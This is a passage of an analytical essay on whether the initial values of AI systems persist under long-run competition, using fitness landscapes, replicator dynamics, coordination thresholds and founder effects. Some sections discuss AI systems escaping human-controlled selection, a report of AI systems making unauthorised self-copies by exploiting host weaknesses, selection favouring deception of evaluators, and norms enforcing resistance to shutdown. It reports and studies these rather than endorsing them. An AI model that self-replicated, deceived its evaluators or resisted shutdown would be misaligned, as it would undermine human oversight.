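# Does the Starting Point Matter? Rugged and Single-Peaked Fitness Landscapes in Long-Run Competition Among AI Systems

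## Peaks, basins and the argument about starting conditions

AI systems can differ in their values and norms, such as how honestly they deal with trading partners or whether they let people switch them off. If many such systems compete for computing power, money and users over a long period, some kinds will spread and others will dwindle or vanish. Whether the initial values affect the values present much later is a question of path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on earlier events or starting conditions as well as on current forces. Evolutionary biologists, game theorists and economic historians have all studied versions of this question, and most of the concepts come from them. The people who build the first widely competing systems will have a great deal of influence over what comes later if starting conditions last, but choosing initial values carefully will have little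 lasting effect if competition erases them.

### One hill and two hills

The fitness of a type of AI system is the rate at which it gains copies or resources relative to its competitors. A fitness landscape maps each possible type to its fitness, pictured as height over a space in which similar types lie close together. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced this picture in 1932. Biologists long used it mainly as a metaphor, as the review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) recounts, but laboratories can now measure the fitness of hundreds of thousands of mutants.

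In this example, AI contractors differ in only one trait, the share of their own work that they check before delivery, measured in tenths. Each new version checks one tenth more or less than the old one and replaces it if it is fitter. The table gives invented fitness values for two markets.

| Tenths of work checked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
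| Fitness, one hill | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fitness, two hills | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In the one-hill market, more checking helps up to six tenths, and beyond that it takes more time than it saves. A contractor that starts at 1 moves up step by step to 6, and one that starts at 9 moves down through 8 and 7 to the same place. Biologists call such a point a peak, or local optimum, meaning a type fitter than every type one small change away. This landscape is single-peaked, so an observer who saw only the final population could not work out where it began.

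In the two-hill market, some customers want quick, cheap drafts and others want work they can rely on, and a middling contractor suits neither group. The fitness peaks are at 2 and 8. A contractor that starts at 4 moves to 3 and then to 2, where it stays even though a contractor at 8 is 50% fitter. To reach 8 by small changes, it would have to cross the valley of less fit types in between, including type 5, which has a fitness of only 1. A contractor that starts at 6 goes to 8. A stable outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which competition leads to it. Here the lower peak's basin runs from 0 to 4 and the higher peak's from 6 to 10. A landscape with many peaks separated by valleys is called rugged.

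A population that starts at 5 has two fitter neighbours, and chance decides which it reaches first. With one trait this happens only on the valley floor, but with many traits it can happen almost anywhere, so Srivastava and colleagues distinguish two kinds of basin. A peak's gradient basin contains the types that reach it if the population always moves to the fittest neighbour, and gradient basins cannot overlap. Its adaptive basin contains every type from which some uphill path leads to it, so adaptive basins can overlap a great deal. On very large landscapes with random fitness values and four variants at each position, an average peak can be reached by an uphill path from about 52.8% of all types. Even on a landscape with a great many peaks, the outcome can therefore depend largely on the order in which improvements arise by chance.

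The second hill in the table comes from a split among customers and involves only one trait. Separate peaks can also arise when traits interact, so that the effect of changing one depends on the state of another. Biologists call this epistasis. Suppose an AI agent loses money lending to strangers unless it keeps records of who repaid, and keeping records is only an expense for an agent that never lends. An agent with neither habit does worse if it adopts only one and better if it adopts both, so "neither" and "both" are separate peaks. If the effects of traits simply add up, and each trait alone has only one peak, the whole landscape has only one peak.

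### When fitness depends on what others do

Each type in the table has a fixed fitness, regardless of which other types are in the market. This is a poor assumption for norms, because the value of a norm for dealing with others depends on how many others follow it. Under frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness depends on how common it and the other types are.

Suppose that AI agents trade in pairs and use two norms for handling a failed delivery. Under norm A the supplier refunds the buyer, and under norm B the supplier does the job again. Two agents that both follow A earn 3 each, two that both follow B earn 2 each, and a mismatched pair ends in a dispute and earns 0. Let x be the share of agents using A. If agents meet at random, an A agent meets another A agent with probability x and so earns 3x on average, while a B agent earns 2(1 − x). If higher earnings mean faster copying,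 A grows only when

3x > 2(1 − x), that is, 5x > 2, or x > 0.4.

When A's share of the population starts at 0.35, A agents earn 1.05 on average and B agents earn 1.30. B's share grows, which lowers A's earnings further, until the whole population is B. When A's share starts at 0.45, A agents earn 1.35 and B agents earn 1.10, and the whole population becomes A. A difference of ten percentage points at the start therefore determines which norm takes over, and the all-B population earns 2 per agent, compared with 3 in the all-A population. In the replicator equation, the standard model of selection in a very large population, A's share x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(5x − 2). The rate is zero at 0, 0.4 and 1, but any small disturbance at 0.4 grows, so only the two uniform populations are stable.

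A's fitness is close to 0 when A is very rare and 3 when everyone uses it, so A has no single height. If we fixed A's height at 3 and B's at 2, we would wrongly predict that A wins from every start. Games of this kind define landscapes, as *Dynamic landscape models of coevolutionary games* (2016) explains, but the landscapes change as the population changes.

One can still plot the population's average earnings, 3x² + 2(1 − x)², against x. The curve is lowest at x = 0.4, where agents earn 1.2 on average, and rises to 2 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, so there are again two peaks, with the threshold at the bottom of the valley between them. This works because both partners in a pair always earn the same amount. Under frequency-dependent selection in general, however, a population usually does not evolve towards a fitness maximum, according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*. "Stable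 outcome" is therefore a more useful term. It means a state of the whole population that competition restores after a small disturbance, which may be a peak or an equilibrium among interacting types.

The example is a coordination game. Suppose an A agent earns a against A and b against B, while a B agent earns c against A and d against B. In the classification of two-type games in *Mean Evolutionary Dynamics for Stochastically Switching Environments* (2013), both uniform populations are stable whenever a > c and d > b. The threshold between them is (d − b) / (a − c + d − b). Raising the payoff for a match on A from 3 to 8 would lower the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. No finite reward lowers it to zero, so a few A agents scattered at random through a very large B population fail however good their norm would be for everyone.

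Living populations have thresholds too. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) cites yeast cells that make invertase, an enzyme for digesting sugar, as a case in which producers benefit only once they exceed a critical share of the population. But theory is much less developed for such cases than for fixed landscapes. Srivastava and colleagues report that no general theory yet covers how interactions within a species alter a landscape's shape or a population's movement across it. A count of peaks on a fixed landscape is therefore, at best, indirect evidence about competition among norms.

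### The argument and its two claims

With these terms, the argument about starting conditions runs as follows.

1. AI systems compete over a long period, and types with higher fitness displace types with lower fitness.
2. Such competition carries the population to a stable outcome.
3. If only one stable outcome exists, the population reaches it from every start, and the starting conditions leave no trace.
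4. If several stable outcomes exist, each has its own basin of attraction, and the starting conditions settle which basin the population is in.
5. Therefore the starting conditions have a lasting effect if several stable outcomes exist, and only if they do.

Here "starting conditions" means the traits, values, norms and population shares of AI systems when open competition among them begins. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, make an argument close to premise 4 about how companies release AI into a society of people, institutions and other AI systems. They argue that most coordination problems have several equilibria, and that details such as the timing and scale of a release may tip the whole system into one that is difficult or impossible to leave. They base this on threshold and tipping-point models, so it is a reason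 to expect basins among AI systems but not yet an observation of them.

The conclusion makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that having several stable outcomes makes starting conditions matter, and the second is that nothing else makes them matter.

The claim that starts matter when there are several stable outcomes is true of the two norms, but in a rather coarse way. Starting shares of 0.45 and 0.95 for A lead to the same end. If every start that developers would seriously consider lies above 0.4, their choice among those starts changes nothing in the long run, even though B remains a stable outcome. The claim also assumes that the population stays in its basin. In a small population, drift (random change in shares that selection does not cause) could easily carry A from 0.45 to below 0.4. Where adaptive basins overlap, premise 4 fails as it stands, because the start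 only narrows the list of possible ends.

A strategy can also influence where a population ends up without surviving there itself. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) models a population with nine strategies under mutual transparency. Of 2,000 random starting mixes, 79.6% went to one equilibrium, which the paper names enforcement, and 20.4% went to another, protection. The initial shares of just two strategies were enough to predict the outcome for 91% of the starts, and using all nine shares raised that only to 94%. A larger initial share of conditional cooperators pushed the population towards protection, but the protection equilibrium then eliminated them. Seeding such a population with conditional cooperators would therefore change its course but fail to preserve conditional cooperation.

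The claim that starting points matter only when there are several stable outcomes looks weaker. A value with no effect on fitness might last because competition does not act on it, however many stable outcomes there are. Computer scientists have also constructed single-peaked landscapes on which the uphill path is extremely long. Srivastava and colleagues describe one in which a type with only 120 variable positions, completing one improvement every second, would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Nobody knows whether such landscapes occur in nature, and the reviewers warn against drawing biological conclusions from them. Still, they show that the starting point can matter for a very long time even when there is only one peak.

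Premise 2 can fail as well. In plain rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the replicator equation sends the shares of the three types round a closed loop for ever, and the starting shares determine which loop. There is no stable outcome at all, yet the start never stops mattering. (It is a fragile kind of influence, since any disturbance moves the population to a different loop.)

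### When AI systems are under selection

This applies to AI only if something like natural selection acts on it. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions that are together sufficient for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits responsible. Software can meet all three. People and programs copy models and prompts and change them by retraining, merging or rewriting. Each new version keeps most of the features of the last, and people and programs use some versions far more than others. Such selection already happens on a small scale in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), where new AI agents inherit mutated prompts and some founding lineages take over.

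Who does the selecting makes a large difference. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). In the breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as they do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Based on decades of experiments with digital organisms, they expect cheating, parasitism and deception to emerge in the ecosystem scenario. In one of these experiments, Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time without anyone choosing the winners, and parasites evolved. They don't think breeding is safe for long either. Farmers select for milk or grain, which doesn't help a cow or a wheat plant escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans keep control because theirs is superior.

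In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich had already argued that meeting Lewontin's conditions settles very little. Dogs meet them, and breeders made many dogs docile. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and for now people decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard. They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* applies the argument to the PNAS article. One of the article's main examples of a drift towards the ecosystem scenario is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which coding agents rewrite their own code, but people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. Boudry also answers the objection that thousands of users now copy and modify openly available models. He says these users are still breeders,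 even though they are numerous and have different tastes, and that most crops and dog breeds came about this way.

PNAS published a shortened version of Boudry's criticism, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered it in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They concede that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. In his response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry repeats that today's systems are fully domesticated, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose.

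Boudry seems to have the stronger argument about the present. The ability to self-copy is only one condition for selection, and the copies would also have to persist, vary and pass on their differences without people deciding which ones continue. His confidence about the future is harder to share. He points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, but a chess program cannot write software or rent a server.

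The dispute bears on when starting conditions begin to matter. As long as people control copying, developers who dislike the norm their systems have settled into can retrain or withdraw them. They can choose to move a population from 0.35 to 0.45, so the initial values last only while developers keep choosing them. Domestication does not remove the threshold, though. If firms prefer agents that can deal with the agents other firms already use, the arithmetic of the two norms still applies when human buyers do the selecting. The question of whether the starting point matters may therefore arise in a mild form well before any AI system escapes control. It arises in full once copying and survival no longer depend on human choices.

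Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) suggests how an auditor might recognise the change. The auditor would check whether a deployed system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist across instances, whether it can vary them, what selection pressures act on it, and how much access it has to resources such as browsers and cloud computers. The paper counts market performance as a selection pressure, so by its criteria a working evolutionary loop can exist while humans are still in control.

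The starting conditions in the argument are then the traits and population shares that breeding has left when control lapses, and these may be far from the values of the first chatbots. A reader of Boudry's essay offered feral dogs as a comparison. They are not wolves; they descend from animals that people bred, and they still wag their tails. Biologists would call this a founder effect, the lasting influence of the traits of the few individuals from which a population grew. The example is encouraging for anyone who hopes that docility bred into AI would survive an escape, but it does not show why the trait lasts. Tail-wagging may belong to a stable outcome that wolves' ancestors never reached, it may not affect a feral dog's fitness, or it may be disappearing slowly.

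## The view that competition reaches one outcome from any start

Some writers expect that the initial values of AI systems will not affect the long-run outcome, because competition will lead the population to the same result from any starting point. The simplest argument for this view is arithmetical.

### A head start buys delay

Suppose that a new type of AI system makes up 0.1% of a population and leaves 1% more copies per generation than the established type. The ratio of new to established is 1 to 999 at first, and selection multiplies it by 1.01 in every generation. The two types are equally common after t generations, where

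1.01^t = 999, so t = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694.

After another 694 generations they have swapped places, and the established type is down to 0.1%. Its large initial lead only delayed its replacement. Even a much larger lead adds little delay. A new type that starts as one in a million, a thousand times rarer, needs about 1,388 generations to reach half the population, which is only twice as long. A bigger advantage greatly shortens the wait. At 10% per generation, a type grows from 0.1% to half the population in about 72 generations.

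Whether the delay matters depends on how long a generation is. 694 generations take less than two years with daily updates, but about seven centuries with one new model a year. For most purposes, seven centuries is long enough for a value to count as lasting.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the general results behind this sum before adapting them to AI. If offspring always match their parents, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by that average. This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. The rise stops only when all remaining members have the highest fitness found in the original population. If offspring sometimes mutate, and chains of mutations connect every type with every other, a very large population settles into one fixed mixture of types. The starting population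 only scales the total numbers, so it doesn't affect each type's final share.

The result with mutation also holds on landscapes with more than one peak. In the market with two hills, a tiny fraction of a vast population would always consist of versions several changes away from the lower peak. Some of these would land beyond the valley, where their higher fitness would let them eventually take over. But the model treats the population as infinitely large, so no type ever dies out completely. In a real population, the crossing could take too long to matter.

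The one outcome can be a lower peak if that peak is wider, because mutation moves most offspring off a tall, narrow peak. In Harris's formula for two traits, a peak of height 10 that is only as wide as the typical mutation gives its population a growth factor of 3.8 per generation. A peak of height 6 that is ten times as wide gives 5.4, so the population on the lower peak wins. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

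### Whatever does not compete wears away

*Meditations on Moloch*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), is the best-known statement of the pessimistic version of this view. It describes competitions in which anyone can gain an edge by sacrificing some other value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without the value. Alexander names this process after Moloch, an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children.

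One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Suppose each farm could earn $1,000 a month in clean water, each unfiltered farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms run filters, each earns $700. If one farm switches its filter off, it earns $999 and the others drop to $699. A farm gains $299 by switching off its filter, however many others have already done so. Unfiltered farms therefore spread from any starting share until no filters are running and every farm's earnings have fallen to zero.

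Fitness in the lake depends on what the other farms do, as it did with the two norms for failed deliveries. But the lake has no threshold like the one in that example, because the same choice does better at every mix of types. The pessimistic version needs cutting corners to be an advantage at every mix, not just at some.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied the same reasoning to AI in 2023, before autonomous agents were in wide use. According to Boudry's summary in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Hendrycks argued that AI systems already undergo a form of natural selection in a ruthless market. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so Hendrycks expected the less scrupulous agent to win more often. He thought some developers might build altruistic systems, but that less altruistic ones would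 outcompete them.

Hendrycks's example resembles the fish farms only if breaking the law gives an agent an advantage no matter how many other agents are lawful. If most firms and most other agents refuse to deal with systems that have a record of cheating, a lawful agent may do better than a lawbreaking one when lawful agents are common and worse when they are rare. In that market, the outcome would depend on whether the share of lawful agents started above or below some threshold. We need empirical evidence, not just the argument from natural selection, to know which kind of market AI agents will face.

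The pessimists have at least one large historical example, the spread of farming. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Guive Assadi argues that farming spread through what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land fed more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Some kept their way of life on remote islands such as the Andamans, which farmers had no ships to reach. This fits the view, because those hunter-gatherers did not have to compete with farmers.

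Assadi imagines something similar for digital minds that are easy to copy and modify. They might evolve to concentrate harder and enjoy work more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly, and they might lose goals that no longer help them, much as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete economically. In space, agents that use all their resources to make more of themselves, and so have what some writers call locust-like values, might gradually crowd out agents that want resources for anything else.

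Assadi acknowledges that the present does not look much like this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at some cost to their economies. Constitutions and religions keep features that their founders gave them long ago. He suggests that selection has not had time to act on such things, because practices that are advantageous at one level of technology may not be at the next. Small advantages do take a long time to spread. A 1% advantage per generation raises a share of 0.1% to only 0.16% after fifty generations, so if the favoured type changes that often, no type may ever take over completely. Assadi thinks selection could catch up if technological change slows down and population growth uses up the wealth that now gives people room to choose.

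However, a future that nobody chose can still depend on where it began. A takeover by norm B, the poorer of the two norms for failed deliveries, would fit Assadi's definition because nobody would have chosen it, but it would still result from the initial shares. Evidence that competition overrides choice is therefore weaker support for a single outcome than it first appears.

Critics of Alexander have mostly attacked the assumption that competition is close to perfect. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are, say, 95% selfish rather than 100%. This may well describe people as they are now, but over a long period the remaining 5% has to survive selection too. If it puts its owners at any disadvantage at every mix of types, it disappears, as the filters did. A reply that works in the long run therefore has to show that niceness gives its owners an advantage.

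### Competition that produces cooperation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to show this in a talk at the Post-AGI workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He accepts that many AI systems may compete very hard, but disagrees with the pessimists about what would be left. He points out that plankton have competed for a very long time in an ocean with few obvious niches, and no single species has replaced all the others. Improving any one ability brings diminishing returns and uses energy that could have gone to another. When a species becomes very common, other species also gain more by specialising in countering it.

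In a simple example of this advantage of being rare, agents of types A and B meet at random, and each earns 1 against its own type and 2 against the other. If A's share is x, an A agent earns 2 − x on average and a B agent earns 1 + x. A's share therefore grows when it is below one half and shrinks when it is above, so every start that includes both types leads to an even split.

Plankton presumably have no values, so the talk's account of where human values came from is more important. Millidge argues that they came from competition, because a group that cooperates is much stronger than individuals who fight each other. Affection and friendship help people cooperate, while anger and even envy help keep cheats and would-be tyrants in check. Societies later turned these drives into teachable ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism, and he thinks liberal societies outcompeted most others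 in the 18th and 19th centuries. A society of AI systems might invent something similar for the same reasons.

He argues that this holds only if the agents have roughly similar power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and have something to gain from trade. They must also meet repeatedly, communicate well and remember who cheated. Their computing power must be limited too. The rule "Do not steal" takes little computation to apply and summarizes a complicated calculation about when theft is worthwhile. An agent that could do that calculation afresh every time would not need the rule.

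Millidge acknowledges that AI systems could fail to meet several of these conditions. One system might become stronger than all the others combined. Systems might merge instead of trading, or hold goals so narrow that they have nothing to exchange. They might also read each other's internal states so well that cheating becomes impossible, and many of the values that exist to prevent cheating would then have no function.

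Readers of the talk objected that the values Millidge predicts are the wrong ones to hope for. One wrote that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another expected agents that use cooperation only as a tool, rather than valuing it for itself, to stop cooperating as soon as betrayal served them better. Several doubted that the cooperation would include humans, given how humans have treated weaker species. Millidge largely conceded this. He replied that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but does not always, and that cooperation among AI systems need not involve people.

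The first systems' values leave little trace in the long run on either Alexander's view or the strongest reading of Millidge. If Alexander is right, competition will wear away even carefully instilled values and leave an empty future. If the strongest reading of Millidge is right, much of the careful work on those values is unnecessary, because competition would produce recognisable values and something like a civilisation anyway.

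The hopeful version has more trouble than the pessimistic one in getting to a single outcome. It relies on repeated dealings, which usually create thresholds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats. Let mutual cooperation pay 3 each and mutual cheating 1 each, and let a player who cheats a cooperator get 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Some agents play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, and the rest always cheat. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two cheats earn 10 each. In a mixed pair the cheat earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. The threshold formula for two-type games gives

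(10 − 9) / (30 − 14 + 10 − 9) = 1/17,

or about 6%. Tit-for-tat spreads if it starts above that share and dies out if it starts below. With a hundred rounds the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Millidge's conditions can make the basin of cooperation very large, but in this model they do not make it the only one. A universe of cheats stays a universe of cheats unless cooperators arrive in sufficient numbers or manage to meet each other more often than chance would allow.

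His practical advice seems to accept this. He recommends aligning as many AI systems as possible, meaning giving them the aims people want them to have, because a well-meaning majority could band together against the exceptions. This is good advice if initial shares matter, but following it would make no long-run difference if every start led to the same outcome.

### A theorem about AI systems that design their successors

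In the farming and plankton examples, evolution proceeds mostly by modest changes. An AI system that designs its successor could produce something very unlike itself, and Harris examines what selection does in that case. He replaces the landscape with an infinite tree of programs that grows from a single root program. Each program designs successors with fixed probabilities, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. People control a program's fitness, meaning the amount of computing resources they give to its descendants, but not what it designs. A program is "reachable" if successive rounds of design from the root can produce it.

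Immediate fitness is a poor guide to success on such a tree, because a very fit program may design useless successors. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor per generation of all of a program's descendants. It is the geometric mean of their average fitness in each generation. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 grows fourfold every two generations, so its exponent is 2, and a lineage with a steady average of 2.2 will eventually far outnumber it. A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant will produce.

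None of this guarantees progress. If each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is a little less fit than its designer, fitness falls towards zero, and selection has no alternatives to act on. Requiring every program to have some fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can still rise and fall indefinitely.

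A stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, does work. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further locked copies. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to that value.

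This example of the proof uses a highest reachable fitness of 2, a locking probability of 10%, and a fitness threshold of 1.9.

- Locked copies with fitness above the line multiply by more than 1.9 per generation and never turn into anything else.
- Unlocked programs above the line multiply by at most 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies, so the unlocked remainder multiplies by at most 1.8.
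- Programs on or below the line multiply by at most 1.9.

The locked copies above the line outgrow everything else combined, and their share approaches 100%. The same reasoning works with a line at 1.99 or 1.999, so average fitness must approach 2.

This looks like a proof that the start does not matter, but "reachable" means reachable from the root. One of Harris's own examples makes the difference plain. The root has a fitness of 1, and each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The change is 0.5 in the first generation, 0.25 in the next, and half as much again each time. A line that improves at every step approaches 2. A program that took the bad first step has a fitness of 0.5, and even if its descendants improve at every later step they only approach 1. (This tree has no locked copies, but the lineage exponents lead to the same conclusion.)

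If both first-generation programs compete, the descendants of the worse one die out, however common it was at first. If the worse one is itself the root, the population approaches 1 and can never reach 2. The outcome therefore depends on which designs are present at the start, whatever their initial shares. The theorem gives AI developers a strong reason to worry about which designs are in the market at all, but no reason to worry about starting with a small market share.

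The theorem also concerns only fitness. Two locked lines with exactly the same fitness stay in the same ratio to each other forever, so if an honest design and a dishonest one were both at the maximum, their early numbers would determine how common each remained.

Harris gives a case in which competition leads to dishonesty regardless of the starting point. Suppose people reward programs for real capability and, unintentionally, for deceiving their evaluators. If the two contributions to fitness add up and evolve independently, then under η-locking the population converges to the highest reachable level of both. An honest starting program would not prevent this as long as some chain of designs leads from it to deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling people, though programs might still find ways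 to cheat the tests.

This result supports the view only to the extent that its assumptions hold, and the real world may not meet them. Permanently locked copies are a demanding requirement, and if reachable fitness has no upper limit, a large share of the population can keep falling to very low fitness. Harris's programs also do not communicate, form coalitions or merge their code. The most important assumption here is that each program's fitness is fixed, whatever the others do. This rules out the thresholds found with the two norms and with tit-for-tat, so the theorem can't be used to determine whether such thresholds exist among real AI systems.

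### What the view implies for action

If competition reaches the same outcome from any start, giving the first AI systems good values that make them less competitive only delays that outcome. The delay may still be worthwhile, because people who live during it benefit and gain time to do something else.

On this view, people can still change the outcome by changing the rules of the competition. If farms on the lake were fined $400 a month for running without a filter, each farm would be better off running one however many others did. Filters would then spread from any start, even one in which almost no farm had them. When a competition has a single outcome, its starting point has little lasting effect, so it doesn't stop a rule change from taking full effect. In Harris's model, people can change the rules for as long as they decide which programs receive computing resources.

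People might also stop the competition. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a power above all the competitors that protects human values. Assadi considers three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so great that a group can safely ignore its rivals. He assumes that such a future is inevitable if all three are missing, so its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. If each safeguard has a 60% chance of appearing when the earlier ones have failed, this lower bound is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Getting it below 1% with equal chances would require about 79% for each.

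Assadi is nevertheless cautious about acting on this. If competitive pressure has shaped history as strongly as he suspects, efforts to stop it have probably had little effect, and new ones may do no better. Stopping it could also be dangerous. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no rivals and so could stagnate without losing power.

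## The view that there are several stable outcomes and the start selects one

On the opposing view, selection among AI systems may be strong, but competition has more than one possible stable outcome. Selection then preserves whichever outcome the start led to, so fiercer competition would make early values more secure. Biologists have looked for a similar lasting influence from the first settlers of islands.

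### What founders leave behind

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr described the founder effect in 1942. In a passage that *The Real Founder Effect* quotes, he points out that the founders of a new population carry only a small part of the variation in the population they left. His example is the reef heron, which is either grey or white. Over most of its range, 10% to 30% of the birds are white. On the Marquesas Islands and in New Zealand all of them are grey, while on the Tuamotu Islands half are white. Chance could easily produce such differences. If 20% of a large population is white and five random birds start a colony, the probability that none of them is white is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With twenty founders it is about 1%. (This ignores any grey birds that carry genes for white plumage.)

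The herons show that a starting point can have a lasting effect, but not that selection could have led to several outcomes. Mayr's bolder idea of 1954, the "genetic revolution", involves several outcomes. *Founder Events and Speciation* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2006) explains that he believed genes interact so much that a chance change in their frequencies can turn selection in a new direction. The founders would put the new population in a different basin of attraction, and selection would then move it toward that basin's stable outcome. Many biologists rejected this idea. According to a University of Rochester seminar page, population geneticists no longer widely discuss founder-event models of how species form.

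Kolbe et al. (2012) tested founder effects in the wild. A hurricane had wiped out the lizards on seven small islands in the Bahamas, and the researchers stocked each island with one randomly chosen pair of brown anoles from a larger, wooded island. The small islands have mostly thin branches, which favor lizards with short hind legs. Between 2006 and 2009 hind legs became shorter on all seven islands, by 6.5% in males and 4.0% in females. But the islands whose lizards had relatively long legs in 2006 still tended to have them in 2009, and differences in vegetation did not explain this.

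Both selection and the founders had affected the island populations, but four years is too short to tell whether they were heading for different peaks. Seven populations climbing the same peak at the same speed would also stay in the same order until the first one neared the top. Populations can even show a strong founder effect while all evolving the same adaptation. In *Variable jackpot individuals provide most alleles for repeated, rapid adaptation to freshwater*, sea-run sticklebacks adapted to fresh water in three separate lakes, although a few of the founders supplied most of the useful gene variants in each.

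### Four sources of several outcomes

Founders can cause permanent differences only if selection pushes in different directions from different starting points. At least four features of AI competition could make it do so.

One source of multiple stable outcomes is traits that help only in combination, such as lending to strangers and keeping records of who repaid. Suppose an agent's design has ten such pairs, and the gains from different pairs add up. Each pair can settle at "neither" or "both", so the landscape has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, peaks. An agent that starts with three complete pairs and changes one trait at a time keeps those three and never acquires the other seven. Daniel Levinthal's 1997 article *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* applies this reasoning to firms. When a firm's attributes interact enough to create many peaks, its form at founding has a persistent effect on its later form,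 because its starting position influences which peak it finds.

Shared norms that benefit their followers only when common, like the two norms for failed deliveries, also produce several stable outcomes, and adding more such norms adds more outcomes. Suppose that three norms give payoffs of 3, 2 and 2 to partners who share them, and nothing to partners who don't. Under the replicator equation, the norm with the largest product of starting share and payoff takes over, because its lead in that product keeps growing. Starting shares of 30%, 50% and 20% give products of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.4, so the second norm takes over even though its payoff is a third lower than the first norm's.

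Agents can also punish each other for breaking a rule. Suppose that obeying some rule costs an agent 3 per round and benefits nobody, and that each agent deals with ten others per round. Enforcers obey the rule and penalise every rule-breaker they meet, which costs the breaker 1 and the enforcer 0.5. If y is the share of enforcers and everyone else breaks the rule, a breaker loses 10y and an enforcer loses 3 + 5(1 − y). Enforcers do better when

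10y > 3 + 5(1 − y), that is, y > 8/15, or about 53%.

Above that share, enforcement spreads until everyone obeys a rule that helps no one, and below it enforcement disappears. Enforcement can therefore stabilise almost any norm, whether the norm tells AI systems to let people switch them off or to resist. But when everyone obeys, agents that obey without enforcing do exactly as well as enforcers, so they can slowly replace the enforcers through drift. If enforcers fall below 30%, an agent that breaks the rule loses less than the 3 it would lose by obeying, so breaking the rule becomes advantageous again. Enforcement is more durable if agents also penalise those who fail to enforce.

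Early arrivals may also keep others out of a niche, meaning a role that can support only a limited number of competitors. Suppose that the market for AI tutors can support 100 copies of the established system. Schools have built their lessons around it, so each copy takes as much room from a newcomer as 1.5 of the newcomer's own copies would. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of competition between species, a few copies of the newcomer can multiply only if the market could support more than 150 of them on their own. A newcomer that could reach only 140 copies alone dies out, even though that is 40% more than the established system could reach alone. If the newcomer had arrived first and schools had built their lessons around it, it would have kept its rival out in the same way. If each copy took only half as much room from the other type as from its own, the two would coexist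 from any start that included both.

### AI lineages that need human help

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, make the clearest formal case for several outcomes in AI competition. They start from the fact that similar AI systems tend to fail together. All copies in a lineage share a policy, and often model weights and hardware, so one fault can bring down every copy. People do much of the work of restoring them. If people prefer to restore copies that have been useful to them, being useful is a kind of insurance against these failures.

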